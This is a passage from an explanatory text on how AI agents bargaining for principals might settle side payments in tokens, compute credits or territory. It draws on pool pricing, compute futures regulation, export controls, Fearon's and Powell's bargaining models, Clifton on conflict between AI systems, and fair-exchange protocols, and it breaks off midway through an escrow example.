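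The choice of token can be just as costly. An x402 seller can accept almost any token on the networks it uses, including ones that hardly anyone trades. Many small tokens trade in pools, which are programs that hold a stock of the token and a stock of dollars or stablecoins and keep the product of the two amounts constant. If the pool holds R dollars, and tokens of equal value at the quoted price, a seller of tokens with a quoted value of s receives, before fees,

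R·s/(R + s)

South gets $654 for tokens with a quoted value of $700 if the pool holds $10,000, but only $412 if it holds $1,000. In the second case South should have refused the deal, because the pool must hold at least $1,750 for South to receive its reservation price. The pool's owners may also be able to withdraw their money before South sells, so a pool that is large enough at the time of the deal may be too small by the time of the sale.

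### The December 2026 cryptography warning

Every payment in this section relies on the difficulty of calculating a private key from a public one. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the companies, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat to the public. The new US standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected, and both companies intend to finish moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

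The statement does not name any algorithm, and the companies are keeping their methods secret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the statement leaves open whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, the branch of mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures. Ordinary wallets on Ethereum and Base use the same curve as bitcoin, so such a weakness could affect USDC payments too. The US government had added to the uncertainty three days earlier. In one notice, the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. In another, the agency and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

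Bitcoin fell to about $41,400 before the joint statement and recovered to $44,600 after it, still down about 25% for the week. 凤凰网 reported that there was no public evidence that anyone had broken bitcoin's cryptography. Borrowing made the fall worse, as exchanges closed more than $4.4 billion of traders' leveraged positions in 24 hours, mostly bets that prices would rise. The drop is therefore good evidence that a scare can wipe out much of the value of a payment fixed in bitcoin, though it does little to show that bitcoin's keys are unsafe.

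If someone found a way to calculate private keys from public keys, wallets whose public keys are already visible would be at risk first. An analyst at the bank Standard Chartered estimates that these wallets hold about 2 million bitcoin. An agent's wallet probably has the same problem, because on Base anyone can calculate a wallet's public key from a payment it has signed. An agent that makes many payments from one address therefore puts any money it leaves there at risk. Using a new address for each large payment and leaving nothing in the old one would limit the loss.

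Stablecoins might be easier to repair than bitcoin. Circle could freeze stolen USDC if it acted before the thief exchanged the tokens, and could issue replacements to the rightful owners. Nobody can do this with bitcoin, and the Standard Chartered analyst expects its lack of central control to make a coordinated response harder. Banks rely on cryptography too, but a bank can stop payments, correct its records and identify customers by other means.

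For a berth payment that settles this week, the possible weakness matters less than a stolen key or a wrong address. It matters more for a payment due in a year, because the network may have to replace its signature scheme before then. A year-long agreement should state the debt in dollars and let North pay through a bank if the blockchain is no longer safe.

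## Paying in compute credits

A compute credit is a claim on a provider's computing service. Providers count credits in money, in GPU-hours (one hour's use of one graphics processor) or in model tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. An agreement can state a debt in dollars but let the buyer pay it in computing time, which may be the cheapest way to pay for an AI developer with spare machines. Most credits work poorly as money because the provider decides who may hold them and when they expire.

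### Four kinds of credit and their terms

| Kind | What the holder can claim | Resale | How it loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider credit | A sum off one cloud company's bill | Usually against the terms | It expires, or the provider raises its prices |
| Reserved GPU-hours | A certain chip on certain dates | Possible on some markets | The dates pass before the holder has work to run |
| Prepaid model tokens | Use of one developer's models | Usually against the terms | They expire, or the developer withdraws a model |
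| Tradable compute token | Whatever machine owners on a network will supply for it | Open, on cryptocurrency exchanges | The token's price falls |

Amazon's promotional cloud credits expire, and its terms forbid holders to sell, rent or otherwise transfer them. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, the balances that customers prepaid to use its models were also non-transferable, could not be refunded and expired after a year. Those balances are in dollars, and each model has its own price per token, so a "prepaid token" is rarely a claim on a fixed amount of work.

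If North holds $700 of such credits, its agent cannot transfer them directly to South's agent. North could ask the provider to issue new credits to South, or it could run South's jobs on its own account. Running the jobs would require South to hand over its data and code, and the provider may regard the arrangement as a forbidden resale. If North lent South its password, the provider would have grounds to close the account before South had used the credits.

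The dollar figure on a credit can also overstate what the credit is worth. If a provider charges $4 an hour for a chip that rents elsewhere for $2, a $700 credit buys 175 hours, which South could have bought for $350. South's agent should convert the credit into hours at the provider's prices, then value those hours at the lowest price available to South.

Reservations are easier to sell. Amazon runs a marketplace for some of its machine reservations and has charged sellers 12% there. The seller cannot choose the buyer, so in practice North would sell its reservation and pay South in dollars. It would need to sell for about $795 to have $700 left after the fee. The San Francisco Compute Company also lets customers resell GPU time they no longer want. Terms differ even within one company. Amazon's customers cannot cancel its Capacity Blocks, which reserve GPUs for set dates.

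Akash is a network on which machine owners bid to host customers' jobs. Anyone can trade its token, but $700 of the token doesn't entitle the holder to a fixed number of GPU-hours. As a medium for side payments, it is a small cryptocurrency with a volatile price and a thin market.

### Value in use and value in resale

Three prices determine what an hour is worth to its holder. Let u be the value of the work the holder would do with it, b the price at which the holder could buy the same hour elsewhere, and s what it could get by selling, after fees. The hour is then worth

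max(s, min(u, b))

An hour of compute is worth at most b to a holder who could have bought one at that price, no matter how valuable the work it does. It is worth at least s, the price the holder can resell it for, even if the holder has no use for it. A ban on resale sets s to zero, and a chip shortage can make b very high. When both happen, the hour's worth depends only on u, the value of the holder's own use, which can differ greatly between two principals.

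An early result on training language models gives an idea of how much. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell as a power of the computing used to train it:

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

Here C is the amount of computing and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the computing lowered the loss by about 11%. The improvement from one more hour of computing is the slope of this curve, which is proportional to C^(−1.05). A lab with ten times the computing therefore gets about 11.2 times less improvement (10^1.05) from its next hour. If both labs put the same dollar value on a given improvement, an hour worth $2 to the small lab is worth about 18 cents to the large one.

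Labs now also use compute for other kinds of training and for running their models, so the formula is only an illustration. The exact exponent hardly matters, because most of the gap comes from the tenfold difference in size, and any small exponent gives a ratio a little above 10. The assumption about dollar values is more doubtful, because a lab that expects to win most of the market by having the best model may value a small improvement far more than a lab in fifth place does.

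If the credits cannot be resold, the direction of the payment matters a great deal. If the large lab pays the small one 350 hours, it gives up compute it values at about $62, and the small lab gains $700. For the large lab to gain $500, the small lab would have to give up about 2,800 hours, which it values at about $5,600.

For a modest payment, the value of compute to each lab is nearly linear in the amount paid. By the error formula for small payments, hours equal to 1% of a lab's computing are worth about half a percent less than a linear estimate. Compute can therefore be nearly linear for each lab and still fail the separate requirement that a unit be worth the same to both.

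Open resale would close this gap, because both labs could then trade hours at the market price. An elevenfold gap is therefore a sign that something is stopping one of them from trading, such as a provider's terms, a waiting list or a lack of cash.

### Markets in computer time since 1968

People have run markets in computer time for almost as long as they have shared computers. In *A Futures Market in Computer Time* (1968), Ivan Sutherland described an auction for time on a PDP-1 computer at Harvard. Users bid for future hours in a currency called yen, and more important projects received more of it. Users could not reuse the yen in a bid until the hour had passed. The auction avoided the rushes and lulls that monthly allotments of time often cause.

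Mark Miller and Eric Drexler extended the idea from people to programs. Their *Markets and Computation: Agoric Open Systems* (1988) proposed software in which each component would own resources, charge others for its services and pay for what it used. In a companion paper, processor time went to the highest bidder, and a task's bid rose the longer it waited. Programs also paid rent for the memory they occupied and lost that memory if they could not pay.

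Spawn, described by Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues in 1992, ran a market for processor time on a network of office workstations. Each idle machine auctioned its next slice of time by sealed bid, and the winner paid the second-highest bid. A program could split its work into parts and give each part a budget to bid with. Programs received processor time roughly in proportion to their funding, so money set their priorities.

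These markets did not spread. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues examined why in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (2005). In many earlier systems, there was too little competition for machines to justify prices, or users cooperated without them. That was changing as rival research groups began to share large networks, but users still struggled to predict what a job would need, value it and express that value as a bid. AI agents may reduce that work, but an agent still has to learn from its principal what finishing the job by Friday is worth.

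Amazon's experience suggests that even paying customers may not want an auction. Amazon began auctioning spare cloud capacity in 2009, but in 2017 it stopped requiring bids and switched to prices that change gradually.

### When an issuer creates too many credits

Sutherland's yen bought only time on one computer. Any group of firms could issue a similar credit today, and members would earn it by running each other's jobs. Each credit's value would depend on how many the group issued.

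*Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2007) models agents that sometimes need a service and at other times can provide one at a small loss to themselves. Every service costs one credit. An agent earns credits only to buy services later, and its best strategy is to work only when its balance is below some threshold.

Suppose ten agents all have a threshold of five credits. If the issuer has created ten credits, several agents will often have none and go without services that others would gladly provide. With 30 credits this happens less often, and everyone is better off. With 50, every agent can hold five at once, and then nobody will work, so nobody can spend. Kash and colleagues call this a monetary crash. The best supply is just below the amount that allows a crash, so an issuer that doesn't know the agents' thresholds risks causing one when it tries to reach the best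 supply.

Generous members can also cause a crash. If some firms run jobs for free, the others have less reason to earn credits, and with enough free service the credits stop circulating. Hoarding credits usually makes the group worse off, but it also makes a crash less likely by reducing the number in circulation.

A credit of this kind is worth accepting only if other members will still want it when South spends it. South's agent should ask how many credits exist and how many services members bought with them last month. A cloud company's own credit is safer in this respect because the company has promised to honor it, but the company can still sell more credits than its machines can serve. South would then face a waiting list or higher prices.

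### Why hours are hard to save or exchange

A holder can keep a compute credit until it expires, but the provider cannot store idle GPU-hours for later use. If many holders redeem their credits in the same week, they compete for the machines available that week.

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) asks whether compute is storable and cites the agency's earlier description of electricity, which people must use as it is produced. Storage links the prices of most commodities at different dates. If oil for March costs much more than oil today, traders buy it now, store it and sell it in March, which narrows the gap. They can't do this with GPU-hours, so an hour in March is a separate good from an hour in December, and the parties to a payment in GPU-hours have to specify the dates.

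A payment in GPU-hours has to specify the type of GPU and how many are linked together. Nvidia's H100 and newer B200 differ in speed and memory, and a job that fits on one B200 may need several H100s. One GPU would take more than two weeks to supply 350 GPU-hours, while 350 GPUs would take an hour, and a job written for one arrangement may not run on the other. Model tokens also vary. Two developers' models divide the same page into different numbers of tokens, and if a model is too weak to do a task, more of its tokens may not help.

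Even identical hardware lacks a common price. In a statement from the US exchange operator CME Group (2026), Carmen Li, chief executive of the price-data company Silicon Data, said companies could pay "wildly different prices" for the same GPU capacity. The CFTC reports that firms set most prices in private deals, and that prices vary greatly by provider, region and type of contract. A paper it cites estimates that the world's AI computing already yields services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year, but the size of this market does not guarantee that South could easily sell 350 particular hours.

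### Price indexes and the delayed futures

A published index could give two agents a price that neither controls. Silicon Data publishes indexes of hourly rents for several Nvidia chips. *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* (Kutler, 2026) describes how its rival Ornn has one too, and how the exchange company ICE plans to base futures on Ornn's index. A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date, so a firm that expects to receive GPU-hours in March could lock in their value now.

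CME planned to begin trading futures on the H100 and B200 rental indexes on 5 October 2026. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets the size of each contract at 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month, and traders could buy or sell contracts for months up to three years ahead. The contracts pay the change in the index in cash and deliver no computing.

The launch did not happen. On 21 September the CFTC extended its review by 45 days to 9 November, according to *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) reports that the agency cited "novel or complex issues". Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026) reports more than 100 responses to the agency's questions.

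The November deadline passed without an approval. In a letter of 4 November, CME agreed to wait at least another 60 days, on condition that no other regulated exchange list a similar contract in the meantime. Trading could start in early 2027 at the earliest, according to 金融界, which relays reporting by the *Financial Times* and *The Information*. *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that other exchanges were still seeking approval for their own contracts on 18 November.

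The regulator's main worry is manipulation. Andrawes Bahou, who runs the start-up Compute Desk, told the CFTC that someone could cheaply move an index of short-term rents because few trades go into it. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, warned that related companies could trade with each other to create the appearance of demand, as some wallets have done on x402. But Don Wilson of the trading firm DRW told the agency's advisory committee that Silicon Data's indexes are robust and hard to manipulate.

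Bahou and Wilson both have money at stake, since Compute Desk is building its own price indexes and DRW has invested in Silicon Data. Piskorski has no obvious financial interest, and the point about related companies follows from how little of the trading is public. According to a compliance specialist cited by Kutler, nobody has to report compute deals, so there is no public record to check an index against.

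A $700 payment is probably too small to be worth manipulating the index for. But a cloud company that owed an AI lab $70 million of computing at the index price might have reason to try. It could possibly raise the index by raising its own posted rates, and a 10% rise in the index would reduce the hours it owed by about 9%. The lab should insist on an index that excludes the company's prices.

An index can also be withdrawn. In July the prediction-market company Kalshi began publishing forward prices for three Nvidia chips and suggested them as a reference for private compute deals. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive complained that his own contract faced a long review while Kalshi already offered a similar product. In September, *Trump administration orders Kalshi to scrap AI price tracker* (Albergotti and Hoffman, 2026)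 reported that the government had ordered the company to withdraw its tracker on national security grounds. Two agents that rely on an index should therefore agree on a second index, or on a dollar sum, in case the first is withdrawn before payment is due.

Even if futures were trading, they would do little to protect the berth payment, because one contract is about twice its size. A contract covers 730 hours of computing, or $1,460 at $2 an hour. If South were due 350 hours and sold one contract to protect itself, it would in effect have sold 380 hours that it did not have. A 50-cent rise in the hourly rent would then cost it $190, slightly more than the $175 it would lose from a 50-cent fall without the contract.

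A larger payment fits the contract better, but EconoTimes notes that an index may still move differently from the rates a particular company pays or collects. One industry group has proposed contracts on the price of model tokens, which would suit a recipient who uses models but doesn't rent chips.

### The berth priced in GPU-hours

At $2 an hour, North will give up to 450 H100-hours for the berth, South needs at least 250, and 350 splits the surplus evenly. This holds only if South can use or sell every hour at that price. If delivery is weeks away, the agents must also choose whether to fix the number of hours or their dollar value.

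| H100 price at delivery | If the deal is for 350 hours, they are worth | If the deal is for $700, South receives |
|---|---|---|
| $1.12 | $392 | 625 hours |
| $1.50 | $525 | 467 hours |
| $2.00 | $700 | 350 hours |
| $2.50 | $875 | 280 hours |
| $3.00 | $1,050 | 233 hours |

With the quantity fixed, the margin is 28.6%, the same as with bitcoin, so both firms benefit only while the price stays between about $1.43 and $2.57. The lowest price in the table reflects a 44% fall, the same percentage by which Amazon cut its on-demand price for H100 machines in June 2025.

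Fixing the value in dollars removes this risk for a recipient that plans to sell the hours or has flexible work for them, but creates a different one for a recipient with a particular job to run. A $700 payment no longer covers the earlier all-or-nothing job of 300 hours once the price rises above $2.33 an hour. At $3, South would need another $200 for the missing hours, and if chips are scarce, it might not be able to buy the hours at any price.

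So the choice depends on what South will do with the hours. If South has a fixed job and no other source of chips, it should ask for the 300 hours it needs, on specified dates, and take the remaining $100 in money. In most other cases it should fix the price in dollars and ask why North isn't paying in dollars. North may have a good reason, such as reserved machines that would otherwise sit idle. South's agent can then bargain for a share of what North saves.

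### Export controls and the recipient's capability

A payment in computing time can be illegal even when a payment in money would be legal. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since October 2022. In May 2025 its Commerce Department warned that renting out such chips remotely may also require a licence, if the provider knows that a customer from one of those countries will train a model for weapons or military intelligence. A cloud company that pays in GPU-hours therefore has to ask who will use them and for what. An agent should not make that judgment by itself, and the judgment is harder if the recipient can resell the hours to someone the payer has never checked.

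Paying in computing also makes the recipient more capable, which matters if the two sides compete. If the large lab in the earlier example gives the small one 1% of its computing, the small lab's total grows by 10%. By the 2020 formula, the small lab's loss falls by about 0.5% while the large lab's rises by about 0.05%. The recipient could also buy chips with cash, but in a shortage it might wait months for them. A payer that worries about a rival's progress should therefore prefer to pay in money, even when its own spare hours would be cheaper.

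## Transferring resources or territory

A principal can also compensate the other side with something it owns, such as land, a radio licence, a supply of electricity or the right to serve a group of customers. These assets are harder to divide than money, and some of them make the recipient stronger in the next negotiation. They are a poor choice for most side payments, but sometimes the two sides have nothing better.

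### When agents would pay in assets

North might have plenty of land and no cash, or South's government might restrict payments in foreign currency. A recipient might also prefer oil in its own tanks to money in foreign bank accounts that it expects a rival to freeze. The stakes can also be larger than any sum the payer could raise. A government with revenue of $10 billion a year cannot pay $200 billion to settle a border dispute, but it might be able to give up a province.

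| Asset | Where its value is likely to jump | What could block the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Land | The recipient completes a building site or a route | Local law, or the people who live there |
| Radio spectrum | The block becomes wide enough for a channel | A regulator's refusal |
| Electricity | The supply becomes large enough to run a plant | A lack of grid capacity |
| A market area | Sales become large enough to pay for a local depot | Competition law |
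| Resources in space | A site on the Moon has both sunlight and ice | The Outer Space Treaty, which bars states from claiming territory there |

Market areas are the most dangerous of these for companies to trade. Competitors that agree to divide up customers commit a crime in the United States, and the European Union can fine them heavily. If North's agent offers to stay out of South's home port in return for the berth, the offer could expose both firms to prosecution even if no manager suggested the idea.

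### Parcels that are worth more together

The linearity test described earlier measures what increasing amounts of a medium are worth. With land, this depends on which pieces the recipient gets. Suppose South wants to build a rail line to its dock across three plots. Each plot is worth $100,000 as storage space, but all three together are worth $900,000 as a rail route, so the first two add $100,000 each and the third adds $700,000. If North pays with the first two plots and a stranger owns the third, the stranger can demand up to $700,000 for it.

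Similarly, when the Netherlands auctioned mobile-phone frequencies in 1998, two large blocks sold for more than twice as much per megahertz as 16 small ones.

Splitting an asset can also destroy part of its value. A farm with one well might be worth $100,000 whole, but $70,000 for the half with the well and $10,000 for the half without it. Using half the farm as payment would then cost the two sides a combined $20,000, plus the cost of any fence between the halves.

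The agents therefore have to value packages of parcels instead of acres. Ten parcels make 1,023 possible packages, so each agent should ask its principal only about the few that make sense as a site or a route. The agents could also divide the income and leave the asset whole. For example, North could put a terminal into a company and give South 7% of the shares, which is easy to measure even though the terminal's cranes can't be divided. Shares also have a threshold at 50%, where the holder gains control.

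### Dividing what cannot be split

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when a settlement would spare both the losses of war. In one example, two states dispute $100. War costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything, so fighting is worth $30 on average to each. Both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

If the prize is a single thing that can't be divided, such as a throne worth $100, no such split exists, because the state that goes without gets nothing and would rather fight. But one state could take the prize and make a side payment of $40 to the other, so that they end up with $60 and $40. Any payment between $30 and $70 would leave both better off than war. Fearon doubts that many disputes are indivisible by nature, because states can in principle pay each other in money or goods, or link one dispute to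 another.

States without money could toss a coin for the prize, which is worth $50 to each. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) generalizes the argument. A war over an indivisible thing is itself a lottery, but a destructive one, so both sides would do better with a lottery that has the same odds and no fighting.

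After the draw, the loser has nothing and can still start a war worth $30 to it. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton gives the example of two countries that draw lots for a holy site. The loser has no reason to give way unless something binds it to the result. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards. On this view, the obstacle is the lack of a binding commitment, and indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. Clifton still lists indivisibility separately, for cases where the parties cannot randomize at all.

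Cash has the same weakness if it all arrives at once. The state that received $40 could keep it, fight for the prize anyway and end up with $70 on average. Paying in yearly instalments that stop if it attacks gives it more reason to keep its word.

Taking turns also gives the waiting side something to lose, but long turns favor the side that goes first. Suppose the prize yields a steady income with a present value of $100, and each year's income is worth 90% as much as the previous year's. If δ is the value of the second state's turn relative to the first state's, the first state gets a share of 1/(1 + δ). With one-year turns, δ is 0.9, so the first state gets about $53 and the second $47. With ten-year turns, δ is 0.35 and the second state gets $26, less than the $30 it could expect from a war. Long turns also give the holder time to fortify the place or wear it out.

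Domestic politics often rules these solutions out. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would become king of Spain. Fearon points out that the candidates could have taken turns on the throne, but that this would have broken too many conventions to be workable. He also thinks nationalism has made it harder for leaders to trade territory than it was in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

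A principal that regards a place as sacred may not give it up for any amount of money. Quasilinear utility then can't represent its preferences, because it assumes that some sum of money can offset any change. Taking turns may still work. At the Cave of the Patriarchs in Hebron, which is holy to both Jews and Muslims, each community normally has its own part of the building, and each has all of it on ten days a year. Israeli soldiers enforce the schedule, which fits Powell's view that the hard part is making such an arrangement binding.

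### When a payment changes the next negotiation

Suppose two states expect to contest something worth 100 units. Each has an even chance of winning and would lose 5 units in the contest, win or lose. Each state's fallback, meaning what it can expect if talks fail, is then 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45. Before the contest, one state cedes land that raises the other's chance of winning to 70%.

| | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
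|---|---|---|
| Giver's chance of winning | 50% | 30% |
| Giver's fallback | 45 | 25 |
| Receiver's fallback | 45 | 65 |
| What the giver could get in a settlement | 45 to 55 | 25 to 35 |

The giver's fallback drops by 20, and so do both ends of the range in which it could settle, so it is likely to lose about 20 even if nobody fights. In general, the loss is the value of the later prize times the change in the giver's chance of winning it, here 100 × 0.2. The giver would lose 5 in a contest with or without the transfer, so that amount doesn't affect the result.

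Suppose the land yields 10 to the giver and 16 to the receiver, and transferring it also shifts 20 of other value from the giver to the receiver. The giver loses 30 in total and the receiver gains 36, so the price should be between 30 and 36. The surplus is still 6, the difference in yield, because the receiver gains the 20 that the giver loses. If the giver's agent looks only at the yield, it might sell for 11 and leave its principal 19 worse off.

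The same correction applies when the land is the payment. If the giver owes 30 for something else, this land alone settles the debt. An agent that valued the land at 10 and added 20 in cash would overpay by 20.

The correction is smaller if the contest is distant or uncertain. If the contest is ten years away and future gains are discounted at 5% a year, the correction falls from 20 to about 12. If there is also only an even chance that the contest will arise, it falls to about 6.

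The receiver should pay the extra 20 in something that doesn't change the odds again. Money usually comes closest, although the giver could spend it on weapons. If 15 units of money also let the giver win back 5 percentage points, 15 would fully compensate it and 20 would be too much. Paying in more land requires the agents to work out two shifts in power instead of one. European states once did this on purpose, under a practice called compensation, in which a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too. Fearon interprets this as a way to make the rivals less likely to attack.

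What the receiver cannot do is pay with a promise about the contest itself. Suppose it takes the land and promises to leave the giver 45 of the 100 units. Once it has the land, it can get 65 by fighting, so it would sooner fight than leave the giver more than 35. Powell derives a general condition for this failure. If neither side discounts the future, promises cannot prevent a fight when

rise in the receiver's fallback > total value − sum of the two present fallbacks

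In the example, the rise is 65 − 45 = 20 and the right-hand side is 100 − 90 = 10. If the land shifted the odds by only 8 points, the receiver could leave the giver up to 47 and still do no worse than in a contest. It could then keep a promise of 45, though it would still be tempted to offer less.

Fearon sees this problem in the Winter War of 1939. The Soviet Union wanted some tiny Finnish islands, apparently to help defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more concessions. The two countries then fought a war that Fearon believes both wanted to avoid.

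A giver can sometimes avoid the shift by keeping the land and transferring its yield. If the land has an oil field, the giver could pay a royalty worth 10 and leave its soldiers where they are. The receiver then has to trust the giver to keep paying, so this suits parties that can enforce a contract.

### Small slices and sudden jumps

One concession can lead to another. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that share a territory. In each round, the first state proposes a new division, and the second either accepts it or goes to war. The first state's chance of winning depends on how much land it held in the previous round.

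If that chance changes smoothly with the amount of land, war never breaks out in the model. The first state takes a slice just small enough that the second would rather lose it than fight. In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, and each slice is

c·(1 − δ)²

Here c is the second state's cost of war, as a multiple of the whole territory's yield in one round, and δ is the value of the next round's yield relative to this one's. If c is 1 and δ is 0.9, the slice is 1% of the territory. A state that starts with half the territory loses all of it in about 50 rounds.

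If the land had no effect on power, the second state would concede 10% at once and nothing afterwards. Because the land does affect power, the state resists each step more firmly, fearing later demands, yet it loses far more in the end. An agent that judges each small transfer separately could therefore accept every one and lose all its principal's land.

How far the concessions go depends on how strongly land affects the odds of winning a war. When a little more land makes a state much more likely to win, the stronger state gradually absorbs almost all of the weaker one. When land matters less, the concessions lead towards a stable and roughly even division, unless the initial division was extreme. Fearon suggests that firms might face the same problem when they bargain over market shares, if a larger firm does better in a price war.

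The smooth case also assumes that the states can divide the territory as finely as they like. But transferring a single mountain pass or river crossing may sharply change the odds of winning a war. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size in these odds can cause a war if the states care enough about the future and one of them already prefers fighting to the current division.

That would be alarming, since natural barriers are common, but Powell shows that the result depends on how the model treats the cost of war. Fearon makes it a fixed sum, which becomes trivial next to the yields of a very long future. If war instead destroys a fraction d of all future yields, the jump has to be at least

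d/(1 − d)

For a war that destroys 10%, that is about 11 percentage points. A low ridge probably wouldn't shift the odds that much, but the only pass through a mountain range might. Powell's assumption seems more realistic for wars that do lasting damage. Before offering land, an agent should check whether any parcel, however small, would sharply change the odds.

### Three territorial purchases

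States have often bought land from each other, and the United States made three of the best-known purchases.

| Purchase | Price | Price per acre | When the seller handed it over | When the buyer paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, from France | $15 million | About 3 cents | December 1803 | In bonds, soon after the handover |
| Alaska, from Russia | $7.2 million | About 2 cents | October 1867 | August 1868 |
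| Danish West Indies, from Denmark | $25 million | About $290 | 31 March 1917 | The same day |

The prices per acre show that a territory's value depends little on its area. The United States wanted the Danish islands, now the US Virgin Islands, because they were near the route to the Panama Canal and because it feared that Germany might take them.

The sellers had poor alternatives to selling. Napoleon was about to go to war with Britain and could not have defended Louisiana. According to Fearon, threats of military action in the US Senate apparently made him keener to sell. Russia doubted that it could hold Alaska against Britain, and Denmark had reason to fear that the United States would occupy the Danish West Indies if it refused to sell them. These deals are evidence that territory can be sold, but not that the prices were fair.

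France and Russia also had little left to contest with the United States, so the correction for later bargaining in the example above was close to zero. Both had reason to want a stronger United States as a counterweight to Britain. Denmark still had Greenland to worry about, and as part of the deal the United States declared that it would not object if Denmark extended its control over the whole island.

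Payment and delivery worked differently in each sale. The United States paid France $11.25 million in government bonds and took over up to $3.75 million of its own citizens' claims against France. Napoleon wanted cash, so France sold the bonds to bankers at a discount of roughly an eighth, a resale loss like the ones described earlier for tokens and computing time. Russia took a larger risk by handing over Alaska before it was paid. The money came more than nine months later, because the House of Representatives did not approve the payment until after the treaty's deadline. Russia had no court to turn to and depended on the American government's wish to be trusted. Denmark avoided this risk by handing over the islands on the day it was paid.

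The buyer took risks too. The Louisiana treaty left the borders vague, and the United States and Spain argued over them until they signed a treaty in 1819. Native nations controlled most of the land and had no part in the sale. France sold its claim against other colonial powers, and the United States later took the land itself through further treaties, payments and wars. An agent that buys territory should check whether someone other than the seller controls it, since the seller's signature may not bind those who control it.

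Attempts to buy territory can also fail. Fearon notes that President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it, but the United States and Spain went to war that year. In 1902, a tied vote in Denmark's upper house blocked the sale of the Danish West Indies for $5 million. A state's agent may find it easier to agree on a price than to get the deal approved, because a legislature can still reject it.

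### Resources divided between advanced AI systems

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) applies these ideas to AI systems much more capable than today's. It draws on game theory and international relations to set out a research programme on avoiding conflict between such systems. The work is theoretical, so it can show which arrangements might hold but not how often real systems would adopt them.

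Advanced AI systems might be able to make credible promises that states cannot. Clifton suggests that two of them could let each other inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a new system whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Such a system could hold a disputed resource, draw lots for it and give it to the winner. In the earlier example, it could also guarantee the giver its 45 units after the land was transferred.

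Clifton also gives reasons for doubt. AI systems may become able to start a destructive conflict before they can make such promises, and a system that stops to build a more transparent successor may fall behind its rivals. Firm commitments can also clash. If each side commits to accepting no less than 60 of the 100 units, no division will satisfy both.

*Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, discusses how groups with different moral views might divide galaxies. Suppose most people want a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way, while a small group wants to create as much wellbeing as possible anywhere. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the small group takes the other galaxies, both get almost everything they want.

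Galaxies would be a poor medium for paying the majority in this case, because the majority has no use for a second galaxy. They would work very well between two groups that value every galaxy equally, but those groups might have little to trade. Forethought considers large gains from trade unlikely when both sides' values are linear in resources and each side wants to use those resources in its own way.

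The exception is when one use of the resources serves both sides. For example, if one group cares only about happiness and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society whose members have both. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives a numerical example with animal welfarists and deep ecologists, who value untouched nature. If the two groups fight for control, each has an expected value of 50. If the welfarists reduce wild animals' suffering in the ways that disturb nature least, each group gets 60 for certain.

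The timing of a bargain could also matter. People who are not yet rich may be satisfied with a modest amount of the goods they want most. Forethought points out that once people with quasilinear utility have plenty of those goods, they value further resources linearly and are much harder to satisfy. An early agreement might therefore require smaller concessions. But nobody can transfer a distant galaxy today, so the buyer would get only a promise about a future claim and would need some way to hold the seller's successors to it.

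## Making sure the payment is delivered

North and South can agree on a price and a medium and still fail to trade, because one of them has to act first. South could take North's $700 and keep the berth, or North could refuse to pay once South has given up the berth. Firms that trade every week under the same courts usually accept this risk and send an invoice. Agents that act for strangers in different countries need more protection, and the kinds available depend partly on the medium.

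### Why the two agents cannot manage alone

Computer scientists study this as the problem of fair exchange. Under the strictest standard, strong fairness, an honest party never hands over its item without receiving the other one. In their survey *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner explain that no protocol can guarantee this if two parties who distrust each other exchange messages without a third party. Pagnia and Gärtner had published a proof in 1999, and the survey credits Even and Yacobi with an earlier one in 1980.

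Suppose North wants a digital code that transfers the berth, South wants a signed payment, and they use a protocol meant to make the swap fair. Some message from South, say the tenth in the exchange, must complete what North needs to use the code. South will send it only if it can already collect the payment, because North might never reply. So after the ninth message at the latest, South can collect the payment but North cannot yet use the code. South could stop there and keep both the berth and the payment, so the protocol is unfair. The same argument applies to any other protocol.

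Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved a similar result for networks in which messages arrive on time, so a faster connection would not help. But a third party, such as a bank, a blockchain or a computer chip, can provide the guarantee. Deposits and reputation do not prevent cheating but are meant to make it unprofitable.

### A bank or a lawyer in the middle

The oldest remedy is escrow, which for the berth would work like this:

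1. North pays $700 to a bank or lawyer that both firms trust.
2. The escrow holder tells South that the money has arrived.
3. South transfers the berth to North in the port's register.
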